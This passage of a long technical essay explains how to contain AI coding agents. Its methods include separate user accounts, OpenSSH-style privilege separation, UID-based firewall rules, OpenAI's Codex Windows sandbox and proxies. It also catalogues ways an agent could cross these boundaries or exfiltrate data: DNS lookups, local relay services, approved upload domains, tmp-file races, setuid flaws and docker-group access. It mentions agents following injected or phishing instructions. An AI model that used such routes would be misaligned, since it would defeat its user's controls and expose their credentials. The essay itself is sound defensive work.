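4. The monitor checks the number against a table of requests it will accept at that stage. At first, the child may request only parameters for the key exchange and a signature that proves the server's identity. Next it may submit a user name, and only after that a password or public key. If the child sends a request that the table doesn't allow, the monitor terminates.
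5. Once the monitor has accepted alice's password, the session has to continue with her rights. An unprivileged process can't change its own UID in this way, so the child exports its encryption keys, packet counters and other state to the monitor and exits. The monitor creates a new process, which switches to alice's UID, loads the state and continues the session.

The monitor signs the data itself and returns only the signature, so the child never receives the private key. The monitor also checks the password itself, rather than accepting the child's report that the password was right. An attacker who takes over the child before login can therefore obtain a signature and submit password guesses, but can't copy the key or declare a login successful.

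After login, the new child still relies on the monitor, which runs as root, to renew encryption keys and create a terminal. The monitor opens the terminal device and passes the child an open file descriptor, the handle through which a process uses a file. The child can then use the terminal even though it did not have permission to open it.

### What the separation cost and what it contained

The change required few edits to existing code and had little effect on speed. Provos and colleagues modified about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and added roughly 3,000 new ones. On a laptop of the time, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and an uncompressed 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the measured variation between runs.

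"Preventing Privilege Escalation" reports that 67.7% of the nearly 26,000 lines in the privilege-separated OpenSSH server, including library code, ran without privilege. From this it infers, in what it calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that about two thirds of newly found bugs would not give an attacker extra rights. The estimate assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. It could be too low, because most of the code that parses packets from strangers, where an attacker would start, moved to the unprivileged child, or too high, because the code that checks passwords and keys stayed in the privileged monitor.

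Their review of past flaws is better evidence. They discuss five that could have given an attacker root:

- an integer overflow in a function that processes network packets
- a memory error in zlib, the compression library
- an error in the code for challenge-response logins
- an off-by-one error in the code that manages channels within a connection
- an error in passing tickets for the Kerberos login system

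An attacker could exploit the first three without logging in, but separation would have confined the attacker to the child process and its empty directory. The last two required a login, and with separation the attacker would have had only the rights of that account. An audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have caught the zlib error, because it was in a third-party library.

Some of the five flaws were unknown when the developers built the separation, so they can't have designed it around those. This lessens the concern that the flaws were chosen to suit the defence. The official advisory for the challenge-response flaw named privilege separation as a solution.

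Provos and colleagues also note that an attacker in the child can still connect to other machines on the local network, use up memory and processor time, or send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor. Their design assumes that the kernel's system calls have no exploitable bugs. These limitations, except for the attack on the monitor, apply equally to an agent with its own UID.

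### A UID for every app and service

Privilege separation spread well beyond OpenSSH. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Privsep and privdrop* lists more than a dozen programs in the OpenBSD operating system that use it, and a developer split the system's logging daemon as recently as June 2026.

Android, which runs on the Linux kernel, applied the idea to ordinary applications by normally giving each app its own UID at installation. UIDs on a phone therefore separate one person's programs, rather than separating people as they do on a traditional Unix machine. A game can't open a banking app's private files for the same reason that alice's agent can't open her cloud credentials. Apps access shared resources such as contacts through system services that check the app's permissions, much as sshd's monitor checks its child's requests. Android could require this because developers wrote their apps for it from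 the start, whereas desktop compilers and package managers usually expect to find their settings and caches in the developer's home directory.

systemd, which starts and supervises most services on Linux servers, can create an account for a single run of a service. With the setting `DynamicUser=yes`, it allocates a UID when the service starts and releases it when the service stops. If the service left files behind, the next service to receive that UID would own them. systemd therefore makes most of the file system read-only for the service, gives it private temporary directories, and keeps any lasting data in a directory whose ownership it manages. A permanent account is better suited to a coding agent that needs its settings, caches and a project from one day to the next.

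### The flaw of 2024 and the rebuilding of sshd

In July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw in sshd, CVE-2024-6387, that could give an attacker root privileges without logging in. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* calls it the first of its kind in OpenSSH in nearly two decades, and it affected the default configuration. The flaw was a race condition in which a signal arriving at the wrong moment could run code that wasn't safe to run then. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), which fixed it, reported that an attack on 32-bit Linux took six to eight hours on average in the laboratory. Nobody had yet demonstrated one on a 64-bit system.

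Privilege separation didn't help against CVE-2024-6387 because, according to the Qualys advisory, the flaw affected code that ran with full privileges and outside any sandbox. Solar Designer (2024) traces the flaw to a bug that Mark Dowd found in 2006 and a later change reintroduced.

A week after the disclosure, Solar Designer announced a related flaw, CVE-2024-6409, in two older versions. It was also a race condition in signal handling, but it occurred in the unprivileged child. Exploiting it therefore gave an attacker only the child's few rights, whereas the earlier flaw could lead to root.

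OpenSSH's developers had started rebuilding sshd before the first flaw became public. As Miller announced in *Splitting sshd* (2024), they began by dividing the server into a program that listens for connections and another, `sshd-session`, that handles each one. The listener could be much smaller because it no longer needed to support the SSH protocol. The same release removed the remaining support for disabling privilege separation.

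A year later, OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) moved the login code into a third program, `sshd-auth`. When a process copies itself, the child starts with a copy of the parent's memory, but a newly started program gets its own memory. The code that strangers can reach before login therefore no longer shares an address space with the code that runs the rest of the connection. In August 2026, OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) also made sshd check whether it accepts a type of key before parsing the key, rather than after, which put some parsing code out of reach of people who haven't logged in.

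Old platforms remained an exception. Provos and colleagues had warned in 2003 that on a system where processes can't pass each other open file descriptors, separation has to end at login. In October 2026, OpenSSH (2026) disclosed a flaw caused by this limitation. On a few systems, such as QNX 6, the process serving a logged-in user still had root's rights, and the user could get it to do things their own account was not allowed to. OpenSSH disabled the two affected options and plans to drop those platforms.

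Privilege separation doesn't help when the server itself lets the wrong person log in, because the intruder gets the account's rights without having to take over any process. *SplitSSHell* (Tokarev, 2026) reported an error in how sshd compared the names in login certificates. In certain configurations, someone with a valid certificate could log in as another user, even root, until OpenSSH 10.3 fixed the error. In November 2026, OpenSSH issued an urgent workaround for a flaw that let attackers bypass the password check on some Linux systems (Hansteen, *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*, 2026).

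### Bernstein's objection

Ten years after releasing qmail 1.0, Bernstein concluded that its many accounts had contributed nothing to its security. He called the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder had stated in 1975, "fundamentally wrong". His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A security hole is a feature of a program that violates the user's security requirements.
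2. Code is untrusted only if it can't violate those requirements, however badly it behaves. All other code is trusted, in the sense that its bugs can harm the user.
3. Taking away rights that a program doesn't need usually leaves it able to damage the data it does need.
4. The program therefore remains trusted code, and somebody still has to find and fix its bugs.

Most of the argument depends on the third step, which Bernstein supports with an example from the Netscape browser. Researchers had prevented a helper program that looked up Internet addresses from reading the disk. But an attacker who exploited a bug in the helper's lookup library could still give the browser false addresses and steal the user's web connections, without needing access to the disk.

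Bernstein applied the same test to qmail. Its documentation said that an intruder who controlled the qmaild, qmails and qmailr accounts still couldn't take over the system. By 2007 he thought this missed the point, because an intruder in qmailr could steal and corrupt everyone's outgoing mail. He attributed qmail's record to having little code and few bugs. He knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, none of them security holes, while Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds of bugs in versions from the same period. Nobody had claimed the $500 he had offered since 1997 for finding a security hole, so he raised the reward to $1,000.

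In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported memory-handling problems in qmail. Bernstein dismissed them, saying no one would give the affected program gigabytes of memory. In 2020 Qualys used one of them to build a working remote attack on a default installation. The attack went through the local delivery program, whose memory the common packages didn't limit. It let the attacker run commands as almost any user, but not as root, because qmail never delivers mail as root. The division into accounts, which Bernstein had also dismissed, thus limited the damage.

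Bernstein complained that limiting privilege leaves the holes in place, though he never denied that it could reduce the damage from some of them. That is a fair criticism for the maintainer of a mail server, who has to fix the bug either way. It matters less to alice, who can't remove every bug from a language model and would much rather lose a project directory than her cloud credentials.

OpenSSH's developers say they have recently received many bug reports that involve AI models. In the announcement that Hansteen reproduces, Damien Miller says that AI agents have sometimes rediscovered a bug within hours. Faster bug-finding helps maintainers remove errors from a small trusted core, as Bernstein recommends, but it also gives attackers a better chance of finding a flaw before users have installed the fix. During that time, containment may be the only protection.

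### Bernstein's throwaway UID

Bernstein's own proposal also uses UIDs, but more strictly. His example is `jpegtopnm`, a program that reads a compressed JPEG image and writes out an uncompressed one. Before running it, a small launcher with root's rights would:

- forbid it to open new files or network connections
- give it an empty root directory
- choose a UID reserved for this one process, and make sure that nothing else is running under it
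- switch to that UID and forbid the program to start other processes
- limit its memory

The program can then do nothing except read its input and write its output. If an attacker supplies an image that exploits a bug and takes complete control of the program, the attacker can choose the output picture, but could have done that anyway by supplying a different image. The program has become untrusted code in Bernstein's sense, and its bugs no longer matter to security. This assumes that the processor doesn't leak secrets between processes and that the kernel has no severe bugs. Ariel Berkman followed this advice and rebuilt a standard picture viewer as a series of such filters.

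The design works because the data comes from one source. A mail reader, by contrast, handles messages from many people, and a bug triggered by one message could let its sender alter or steal the others. Restricting the program's access to the operating system doesn't prevent this, because the program needs all the messages to do its job. Bernstein suggests keeping data from different sources apart for as long as possible, so that only the code that merges it has to be trusted.

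By this standard, OpenSSH did better than qmail. Each sshd child process serves one connection, so before login it processes data from only one client, and it can affect little beyond that client's session. The child is still partly trusted, because it can open network connections and obtain a signature from the monitor. But it is much closer to the image converter than to `qmail-remote`, which handles outgoing mail for the whole system. That may explain why the separation contained so many of OpenSSH's flaws.

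### How far the comparison with coding agents holds

Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker has complete control of the child and can make any system call from it. The same assumption suits a coding agent, whether it has followed an injected instruction or made a mistake.

The monitor's way of handling secrets can also be applied to coding agents. The monitor performs operations with the private key and returns the results, so the child never needs the key. The Illuminated Computing developer does something similar when he pushes Claude's commits himself. A harness could do the same by keeping the login token for the model provider under one UID and running the agent's shell commands under another. If the whole harness runs as `agent`, as it does when alice starts it with `sudo -u agent`, any command the agent runs can read any token the harness stores in that account's files.

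The comparison does not extend to the list of permitted requests. Before login, sshd's child needs only a few kinds of request, and the monitor accepts some of them only once. An agent fixing a test may need a compiler, a package manager, a database and a script it wrote a minute earlier. Nobody could list all of these in advance, and a list that allowed a general-purpose shell would exclude very little. *Privman* (Kilpatrick, 2003), which presents a library for adding privilege separation to existing programs, warns that a privileged server that grants every request gives only an illusion of security. An attacker would send the requests to the server. A `sudo` rule that let the agent's account run any command as Alice would give her the same illusion.

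An agent also can't run in an empty root directory, because it needs the project and its tools. An agent with its own account resembles sshd's child process after login, which has all the rights of an ordinary user. sshd normally relies on the kernel to keep that user out of other users' files, which Unix has always had to do because it was built for machines that many people shared. The child after login is therefore a better precedent for an agent than the tightly confined child before login.

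The monitor also terminates when it receives a forbidden request, which ends the session, whereas the kernel only refuses the request, so the agent can try another route.

Bernstein's objection applies especially strongly to coding agents because they combine data from many sources. The model processes alice's instructions, the project's files, error messages, web documentation and the contents of downloaded packages together, and text from any of them can influence everything the agent writes afterwards. There is no obvious way to delay the merge, because the agent has to combine these sources to be useful.

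Whether the agent counts as trusted code therefore depends on what alice wants to protect. If the permissions are correct and the agent has no way around them, it can't read her cloud credentials or change her other projects, so she doesn't have to trust it with those. It can still put a flaw or a hidden instruction into the code in `/srv/app`, so she has to either trust it with that project or review what it produces.

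She also has to be careful how she uses that code. sshd packages the state a child hands over so that corrupted data can't affect the monitor. Alice has no such safeguard if she runs the agent's new test suite from her own account, because the tests then run with UID 1000 and can read everything she can. She could run them as `agent` instead, or under a throwaway UID from systemd. A test run is one of the few parts of an agent's work that come close to Bernstein's design, because it takes a source tree as input and produces a list of results. However, tests that need a database or the network will require more access than his image converter did.

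## Limiting network access by account

File permissions don't restrict network access. An agent with UID 1001 can't open alice's cloud credentials, but it can send whatever it can read to any address on the Internet. That includes all of `/srv/app`, every world-readable configuration file and any key she has given the agent. McCanna raised this complaint when he gave up on separate accounts. But a separate account makes network access easier to restrict, because a firewall can apply different rules to the agent's connections and alice's.

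### Firewall rules that match a UID

A process reaches the network through a socket, and Linux keeps a record of the user ID that created each socket. When a packet leaves the machine, the kernel's packet filter can compare that ID with a rule. The test is called `meta skuid` in nftables, the current system for writing such rules, and `owner` in the older iptables. Root could load these rules on alice's machine:

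```
table inet agent {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;
    meta skuid 1001 ct state established accept
    meta skuid 1001 oifname "lo" tcp dport { 3128, 5432 } accept
    meta skuid 1001 reject
  }
}
```

The kernel tries the rules in order for each outgoing packet. Packets from alice's own programs match none of them, so the default policy lets them through. For the agent's packets, the first rule allows traffic on connections that already exist. Without it, alice couldn't connect to a web server that the agent is testing, because the kernel would reject the server's replies. The second rule allows new connections to two ports on the machine itself, one for a database and one for a filtering proxy, which makes approved outside connections for the agent. The last rule rejects everything else.

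Child processes inherit the UID, so the rules apply to every program the agent starts, including the install script of a downloaded package. Only root can remove them. The rules use `inet`, so they cover both IPv4 and IPv6. With iptables, alice would need a second set of rules for IPv6, and without it the agent could still reach any site that supports IPv6.

The filter checks which account created a socket, even if another account is now using it. If one of alice's programs opened a connection and passed it to the agent, the rule would treat the traffic as coming from UID 1000. Traffic from a container with its own network usually doesn't match the rule either, because the host only forwards those packets and has no local socket for them.

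Services on the same machine are a more common gap. If alice allows the agent to connect to every local port, and a program listening on one of them fetches web pages on request, the agent can use that program to reach outside hosts. The program connects under its own UID, so the firewall allows it. The rules above name two ports for this reason. Programs on the same machine can also communicate through Unix sockets, which usually appear as files. The packet filter doesn't check that traffic, so alice has to rely on the sockets' file permissions.

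Name lookups can also leak data. To find a site's numeric address, a program usually queries a resolver service on the same machine, which forwards the query under its own UID. The server responsible for the domain receives the full name in the query. Anyone can register a domain and run its server, so a lookup can carry a short secret out of a machine that allows no other outside traffic. The rules above block lookups through the resolver's network port, but many Linux systems also accept them through a Unix socket. To block that route, alice has to disable the socket or hide it from the agent, and let the proxy look up names after checking them against its list.

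Letting the agent reach some sites but not others requires a proxy, because a packet filter works with numeric addresses, while people approve sites by name. A large site may use many addresses that change over time, and unrelated sites often share one. A firewall rule for the agent's UID is therefore best used to block all of the agent's traffic except connections to the proxy. The proxy should run under its own account so that the agent can't alter it.

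If alice starts the whole harness with `sudo -u agent`, the agent's account needs access to at least one outside destination, because the harness has to reach the model provider. If she instead runs the harness under her own account and only the agent's commands as `agent`, she can block all network access for those commands. OpenAI settled on this arrangement when it built a sandbox for Codex on Windows.

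### Why Codex on Windows needed separate accounts

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when the engineer David Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything unchecked. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (dated 13 May 2026 in Vaughan's 2026 *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*) describes the sandbox OpenAI built to replace that choice. It was meant to let Codex read almost any file, write only in the project, and use the Internet only with the user's permission.

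OpenAI first considered three existing Windows features, including AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance. Codex's needs can't be listed in advance because it runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else a task calls for. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. Wiesen considered it a much stronger boundary, but Codex needed to work directly on the user's files with the user's own tools, and home editions of Windows don't include Windows Sandbox.

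OpenAI needed a permission that applied only to Codex, which Windows integrity levels couldn't provide. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high, and a process can't write to anything with a higher label than its own. If OpenAI had run Codex at the low level and given the project a low label, that label would have opened the project to every low-integrity process on the machine.

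OpenAI's first prototype of a Windows sandbox for Codex didn't ask for administrator rights. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers, or SIDs, which play much the same role as Unix user and group IDs. OpenAI created a SID that belonged to no user, called `sandbox-write`, and gave it permission to write in the project, except in a few directories such as `.git`. Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token, which records the process's identity and includes a list of SIDs. Windows lets a process with such a token write to a file only if both the user and at least one SID on the list have permission.

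If a command tried to change a file in the user's documents folder, the user would pass the first check, but `sandbox-write` would normally fail the second. The list also contained the current login session and Everyone, the group that covers all users, so a write to a folder that Everyone may write to would pass both checks. This is probably why OpenAI's *Windows*, the user documentation for Codex, warns that the sandbox can't fully protect such folders.

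The prototype's network limits were much weaker, because installing a rule in Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights. OpenAI instead set environment variables that pointed programs to a proxy at a local address where nothing answered. It set another variable to make Git's SSH connections fail immediately, and put a directory of dummy `ssh` and `scp` commands ahead of the real ones in the search path. Git and package installers would then fail, and the user could decide whether to allow the connection.

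These settings restricted only programs that followed them. A program that opened its own socket could still connect, and Wiesen points out that plenty of harmless software does this. He calls the protection "advisory" and says OpenAI hadn't designed it to withstand hostile code. Windows itself enforced the limit on writing, so a malicious program could use the network almost freely even though its access to the user's files was restricted.

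OpenAI decided this justified dropping its rule against administrator rights. But it still needed a way for Windows Firewall to recognise Codex's commands, and most of the available criteria were too broad or too narrow.

| What the rule would match | Result |
|---|---|
| The `sandbox-write` SID | Windows Firewall doesn't support this |
| The real user's account | Blocks the user's own programs too |
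| `codex.exe` | Misses Git, Python and other programs that Codex starts |
| `python.exe` | Blocks every Python program, whoever starts it |
| A port, such as 443 | Blocks one type of traffic for everyone and leaves other ports open |
| A separate account | Blocks only the commands that run under it |

The current design therefore creates two local accounts. Firewall rules block all outbound access for `CodexSandboxOffline` but don't apply to `CodexSandboxOnline`, so Codex can control a command's network access by choosing which account runs it. Both accounts still use write-restricted tokens with the same list of SIDs. OpenAI added the accounts because firewall rules could target a user but not a restricted process belonging to that user. They weren't needed to protect files from change, which the prototype already did.

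### What the accounts cost

An administrator has to approve the setup. A separate program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, creates the accounts and the firewall rules, then encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the accounts can't read them. Because this program does the setup, the main one, `codex.exe`, can run without administrator rights.

Starting a command also became more complicated. `codex.exe` runs as the real user, and Windows wouldn't reliably let it start a process with a restricted token for a different user, so OpenAI added another program, `codex-command-runner.exe`. Codex starts the runner under one of the sandbox accounts, and the runner creates the restricted token and starts the command with it.

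The biggest drawback is weaker confidentiality. By default, Windows prevents one user from reading another's profile directory, which holds documents, settings and often credentials. Mode 750 on alice's home directory gives her the same protection. OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever the user could, so the setup program gives the sandbox accounts read access to the real user's profile and to the directories for Windows and installed programs.

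Under these permissions, an agent following the phishing prompt from Anthropic's exercise could probably still read a credentials file in the profile. If the command ran as `CodexSandboxOffline`, the firewall would block the upload. If it ran as `CodexSandboxOnline`, the upload would also succeed. OpenAI's accounts protect files from change and restrict network access, but they lack most of the confidentiality that alice's `agent` account provides.

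Read access can also be narrower. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile that lets Codex read only the project and the minimal paths that common developer tools need, and denies access to `.env` files. But the example uses Unix-style paths, and a developer has to choose those restrictions. The profile also allows connections to all of GitHub's subdomains.

Users have also reported that the setup damaged permissions on their machines. *Windows sandbox workspace-write can corrupt directory ownership to CodexSandboxOffline*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes some project directories that belonged to the sandbox account instead of the user's own. Codex couldn't edit files there, restarting the computer didn't help, and the user had to repair the permissions as an administrator. Another forum post, *Codex Desktop for Windows*, describes a setup program that failed to start and a separate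 permissions problem that remained after the user worked around the failure.

Gadget Hacks, a technology site, reports that other users traced broken SSH connections and failures in unrelated programs to the permissions Codex had changed. The SSH connections may have failed because OpenSSH refuses to use a private key that other accounts can read, and a rule that opens the whole profile to two new accounts can make the key readable to them. These are individual complaints, so they don't establish how common the problems are or whether OpenAI has since fixed them. The problems resemble those Linux users have when two accounts need access to the same project files.

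Company policy can prevent this setup. According to OpenAI's documentation, some managed computers block new local accounts or firewall changes. Others allow the accounts but don't let them start commands. Codex can then fall back to the earlier design, which OpenAI calls the "unelevated" sandbox, and the network limits become advisory again. A developer who relies on the firewall should check which mode is active. Both modes use a private desktop by default, which separates the agent's commands from the windows on the user's screen.

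In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system that could take over some of this work. A developer specifies the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the policy with a suitable form of isolation. One form, session isolation, runs the agent under a distinct user account, keeps it away from the user's desktop and clipboard, and records the agent's activity under its own identity.

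Microsoft's announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers* later made the system generally available. Its example is an agent that may edit a website's source code but may only read the production server's configuration. That policy would protect the running site, but the agent could still see any password in the configuration.

It is less clear whether Codex has moved to MXC. In Microsoft's June post, Wiesen said only that the system let OpenAI "explore new patterns" for running code safely, while GitHub's command-line agent had already adopted it. 快科技's *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October release, names Codex among other agents. That suggests some form of support, but not that OpenAI has stopped using its own accounts. According to Bolin's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026), Codex's sandbox also included a network proxy by November.

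### What an approved destination allows

A proxy can restrict an agent to a list of approved sites, and Claude Code's sandbox limits the domains that shell commands can reach. But approving a site allows everything the agent can do there. In the Claude Cowork case, the filter had to approve `api.anthropic.com` for the product to work, and that address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account whose key the sender has.

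Anthropic concluded that an entry on such a list is better understood as a "capability grant" than a destination. This also applies to sites that developers routinely approve, such as GitHub. An agent allowed to download code from GitHub can also upload code there with any suitable credential, including one that isn't the developer's. Withholding alice's GitHub key protects her repositories from unwanted changes, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending her source code to someone else's repository.

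Anthropic's stricter filter is a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. It checks both where a request goes and who it acts for, accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It also blocks headers that could make the server fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't check who a request acts for on its own servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer's program, and only the virtual machine has the information to tell them apart.

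This kind of filter is harder to build than a list of names. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request to read the token, and its developer has to know how every approved service identifies its users. Anthropic could do that for its own service, but Alice would have to do it separately for GitHub, a package registry and any other site that accepts uploads. Anthropic also notes that its virtual machines and other established tools had been dependable, but the proxy it had written itself failed.

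A simpler approach is to avoid contacting the outside site. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's configuration for its own staff, in which Codex fetches web pages only from OpenAI's cache. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In the published configuration, an automatic reviewer handles those approvals, so this part of the policy depends on a model's judgement.

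Anthropic's warning that more capable models are better at getting around restrictions also applies to network rules. Blocking all outside access leaves less room for mistakes than allowing a long list of approved sites. Alice could use a second account with access to a package registry to install what a project needs, then run the builds and tests under `agent`, which would have no outside access.

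## Known ways across the account boundary

File permissions keep the agent out of alice's files, and firewall rules limit its connections, but the two accounts still share temporary directories, programs that run as root, background services and the project itself. They also share the kernel, as containers do. Most published ways across the account boundary depend on one of these shared resources. Distributions block some of these ways by default and leave others for the user to block.

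### Temporary directories

Linux lets every account create files in `/tmp` and `/var/tmp`. Both directories have the sticky bit, which stops the agent from deleting or renaming alice's files there. But the agent can still create a file under a name that one of alice's programs is about to use. According to systemd's *Using /tmp/ and /var/tmp/ Safely*, a program that picks a guessable name may fail because the file already exists, or may use an untrusted file.

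The best-known flaws of this kind involve symbolic links, files that point to another path. A program checks a name in `/tmp`, and another user puts a link there before the program opens it. The program then follows the link and writes, with its own rights, to a file the other user had no right to change. Hard links, which give a file a second name, cause similar problems. Ubuntu's *File handling* describes a user who makes a hard link in their home directory to the file that holds the system's password records. The user still can't read it, but a privileged program working in that directory might open it by mistake.

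Hundreds of programs have had such flaws over the years, according to the Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/*. Linux now has four settings that block the usual patterns even when a program is carelessly written.

| Setting | What the kernel refuses |
|---|---|
| `protected_symlinks` | Following a symbolic link in a sticky, world-writable directory, unless the link belongs to the user who follows it or to the directory's owner |
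| `protected_hardlinks` | Making a hard link to a file that the user neither owns nor can read and write |
| `protected_regular` | Opening another user's file in such a directory when the program meant to create a new one, unless the file belongs to the directory's owner |
| `protected_fifos` | The same for named pipes, through which programs pass data to each other |

systemd's *50-default.conf*, as Debian's testing release ships it, turns on all four. Ubuntu has restricted hard links since version 10.10 and also restricts symbolic links. The other two are less certain there. An old bug report by Balint Reczey led Ubuntu to remove them from its systemd package on the grounds that the kernel should set them. Alice can check with `sysctl fs.protected_regular fs.protected_fifos`.

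From version 2.1.59, Claude Code's `/copy` command saved each reply from the model to the same path, `/tmp/claude/response.md`, with mode 644. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), any local user could read the reply, which might contain credentials. A local user could also create the directory and a link in advance to make the reply overwrite a different file. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.128.

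The flaw is rated only medium severity because exploiting it requires a second user on the machine and someone who runs the command. A separate agent account supplies that second user. If alice had also run Claude Code under her own account, an agent with UID 1001 could have read the replies she copied. The kernel's rule for symbolic links wouldn't have prevented the overwrite, because it covers only links directly inside a sticky, world-writable directory, and this link would have been one level deeper.

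A private `/tmp` removes the shared directory. systemd can give a service its own temporary directories, which appear to it under the usual names. Red Hat (2014) reported that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 did this by default for several daemons, including the Apache web server. But each service has to opt in, and programs that exchange files through `/tmp` stop working. jai gives its agents a private `/tmp`, whereas an agent that alice starts with `sudo -u agent` uses the shared one.

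The code that sets up private directories can also have flaws. In March 2026 Qualys' *CVE-2026-3888* (2026) disclosed one that let a local user become root on default installations of Ubuntu Desktop 24.04 and later. Snap applications get a private `/tmp`, and systemd regularly deletes old temporary files. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3888* (2026) explains that an attacker could re-create the private directory after systemd deleted it. Ubuntu rated the attack complex and released fixes for every version back to 16.04.

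### Programs that run as root for anyone

Some ordinary tasks need rights that the user doesn't have. To change her password, for example, alice has to change a file that only root may write. Unix handles this with setuid programs, which have an extra bit set in their mode and usually run as root. `sudo` and `pkexec` both work this way. `pkexec` is a similar command from polkit, the system that decides which users may carry out privileged actions. Most of the other setuid programs on current systems only need to read the caller's own password record, according to the abstract of a 2025 All Systems Go! talk, *Accessing shadow records via varlink*.

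A setuid program receives its arguments and environment variables from an untrusted user, who may become root if the program mishandles them. Alice can keep the agent out of the group that may use `sudo`, but the agent can still start `sudo` and reach any bug in the code that runs before `sudo` rejects the request.

In January 2021 Qualys disclosed such a bug, CVE-2021-3156. One part of `sudo` removed backslashes that another part was supposed to have added. In one unusual mode the other part hadn't added them, so `sudo` read past the end of the text and overwrote memory. According to sudo's *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping*, any local user could exploit the bug without a password, even one not listed in the `sudo` configuration. Rapid7 dates the faulty code to July 2011.

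Red Hat's *CVE-2021-4034* describes a flaw in `pkexec`, which miscounted its arguments and could treat environment variables as commands. ADMIN Magazine's *Another Serious Flaw Found in All Major Linux Distributions* traces the error to the first version, more than 12 years earlier, so it affected every distribution that relied on polkit.

A recent change to `sudo` caused CVE-2025-32463. `sudo` had an option to run a command with a different root directory, if the configuration allowed it. From version 1.9.14, `sudo` switched to the user's chosen directory while it was still checking the user's permissions, which let an attacker make `sudo` load the attacker's own code (Miller, 2025, *CVE-2025-32463*). Todd Miller, `sudo`'s maintainer, reversed the change in version 1.9.17p1 and announced that he would remove the option, since few people seemed to use it. Three months later CISA (2025), the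 US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities.

All users can do about such flaws is install the fixes promptly. The Illuminated Computing developer now upgrades packages by hand more often, even though his machine installs security updates automatically. He doesn't trust a model to understand that exploiting a vulnerability is unacceptable, and he thinks a future model might find new vulnerabilities by itself.

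### Taking setuid programs away from the agent

Alice can keep the agent from running `sudo` before the next bug in it is found, because the agent rarely needs any setuid program. Synacktiv, a security company, recommends removing the setuid bit from programs that work without it, as `ping` does in Debian 13, or letting only one group run setuid programs. For `sudo`, alice can choose a group that includes her but not the agent, and set the mode to 4750. The 4 keeps the setuid bit, and the final 0 prevents the agent, which is outside the group, from running the program. On Debian and Ubuntu, the `dpkg-statoverride` command makes such a change permanent. This defence requires the agent to have its own UID, because the kernel couldn't allow alice to run `sudo` and refuse an agent that ran as alice.

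Mounting a file system with the `nosuid` option makes the kernel ignore setuid bits on all its files. The option suits home directories, removable disks and `/tmp`, which shouldn't contain setuid programs. It can't protect against flaws in `sudo`, which is installed with the other system programs on a file system where setuid has to work.

The most thorough defence applies to processes instead of files. Since version 3.5, Linux has let any process set a flag called `no_new_privs`. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes how it works. Every child process inherits the flag, and no process can clear it. When a process with the flag starts a setuid program, the program runs with the caller's UID instead of root's, so a bug in it gives the caller nothing new. Alice can set the flag when she starts the agent:

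```
sudo -u agent setpriv --no-new-privs claude
```

Here `sudo` switches to the agent's account before `setpriv` sets the flag, so alice can still use `sudo` herself. The protection is complete only if every process under the agent's UID has the flag. A scheduled job or a separate login under that account would start without it, so alice should disable both. The flag also doesn't affect a root process that is already running and takes requests from the agent.

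Linux doesn't set this flag for ordinary logins, because `sudo` and `su` would stop working. systemd's `run0`, which Debian 13 documents in its manual pages, can replace both without being a setuid program. According to systemd's *run0*, it sends a request to the service manager, which already runs as root and starts the command afresh after polkit has authenticated the user. The command gets its own terminal and inherits no security credentials from the caller.

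SUSE's developers are trying to run whole systems with `no_new_privs` set. openSUSE's *File README of Package enable-no_new_privs* describes an optional package that disables setuid programs entirely and replaces `sudo`, `su` and `pkexec` with `run0`. The project began with a system for hosting containers, and openSUSE Hack Week listed testing on the KDE and GNOME desktops as a goal. In *Making NoNewPrivs the default*, Kukuk (October 2026) said that this already works for many uses but still fails in some cases. Developers who run agents on a desktop therefore still have to set the flag themselves.

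### Rights that somebody granted by mistake

Even a boundary without bugs can fail if its owner gives the agent too much access, which is easy to do with `sudo` rules. The Illuminated Computing developer recalls that in his first job he could use `sudo` only to edit one web server configuration file. The editor was Vim, which can also run other commands, and once, in a hurry, he may have used it to do more than the rule was meant to allow. A rule that permits a program permits everything that program can do, and most editors, interpreters and package managers can start other programs. `sudoedit`, a safer mode of `sudo`, runs the editor with the user's own rights on a copy of the file. A new account has no `sudo` rules, and an agent that needs something done as root can ask alice.

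Adding the agent to the `docker` group has a similar effect, because in practice it gives the agent root access. Docker's usual background service runs as root, and anyone in the group can tell it to start a container with any of the host's directories mounted inside. The service opens those directories as root, so the agent's UID no longer restricts it.

New accounts don't belong to the docker group, but developers often add them because container commands otherwise fail with a permission error. The Illuminated Computing developer refused to add Claude's account. He is considering Docker's rootless mode, which runs the service under an ordinary account with only that account's permissions. If that doesn't work, he plans to give Claude a separate computer.

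Secrets in world-readable files are a more common mistake, and alice can look for them:

```
sudo -u agent find /etc /srv /var -type f -readable
```

The command lists every file in those directories that the agent can read. The list will be long and mostly harmless, but it is worth checking for passwords in service configuration files that the agent could find.

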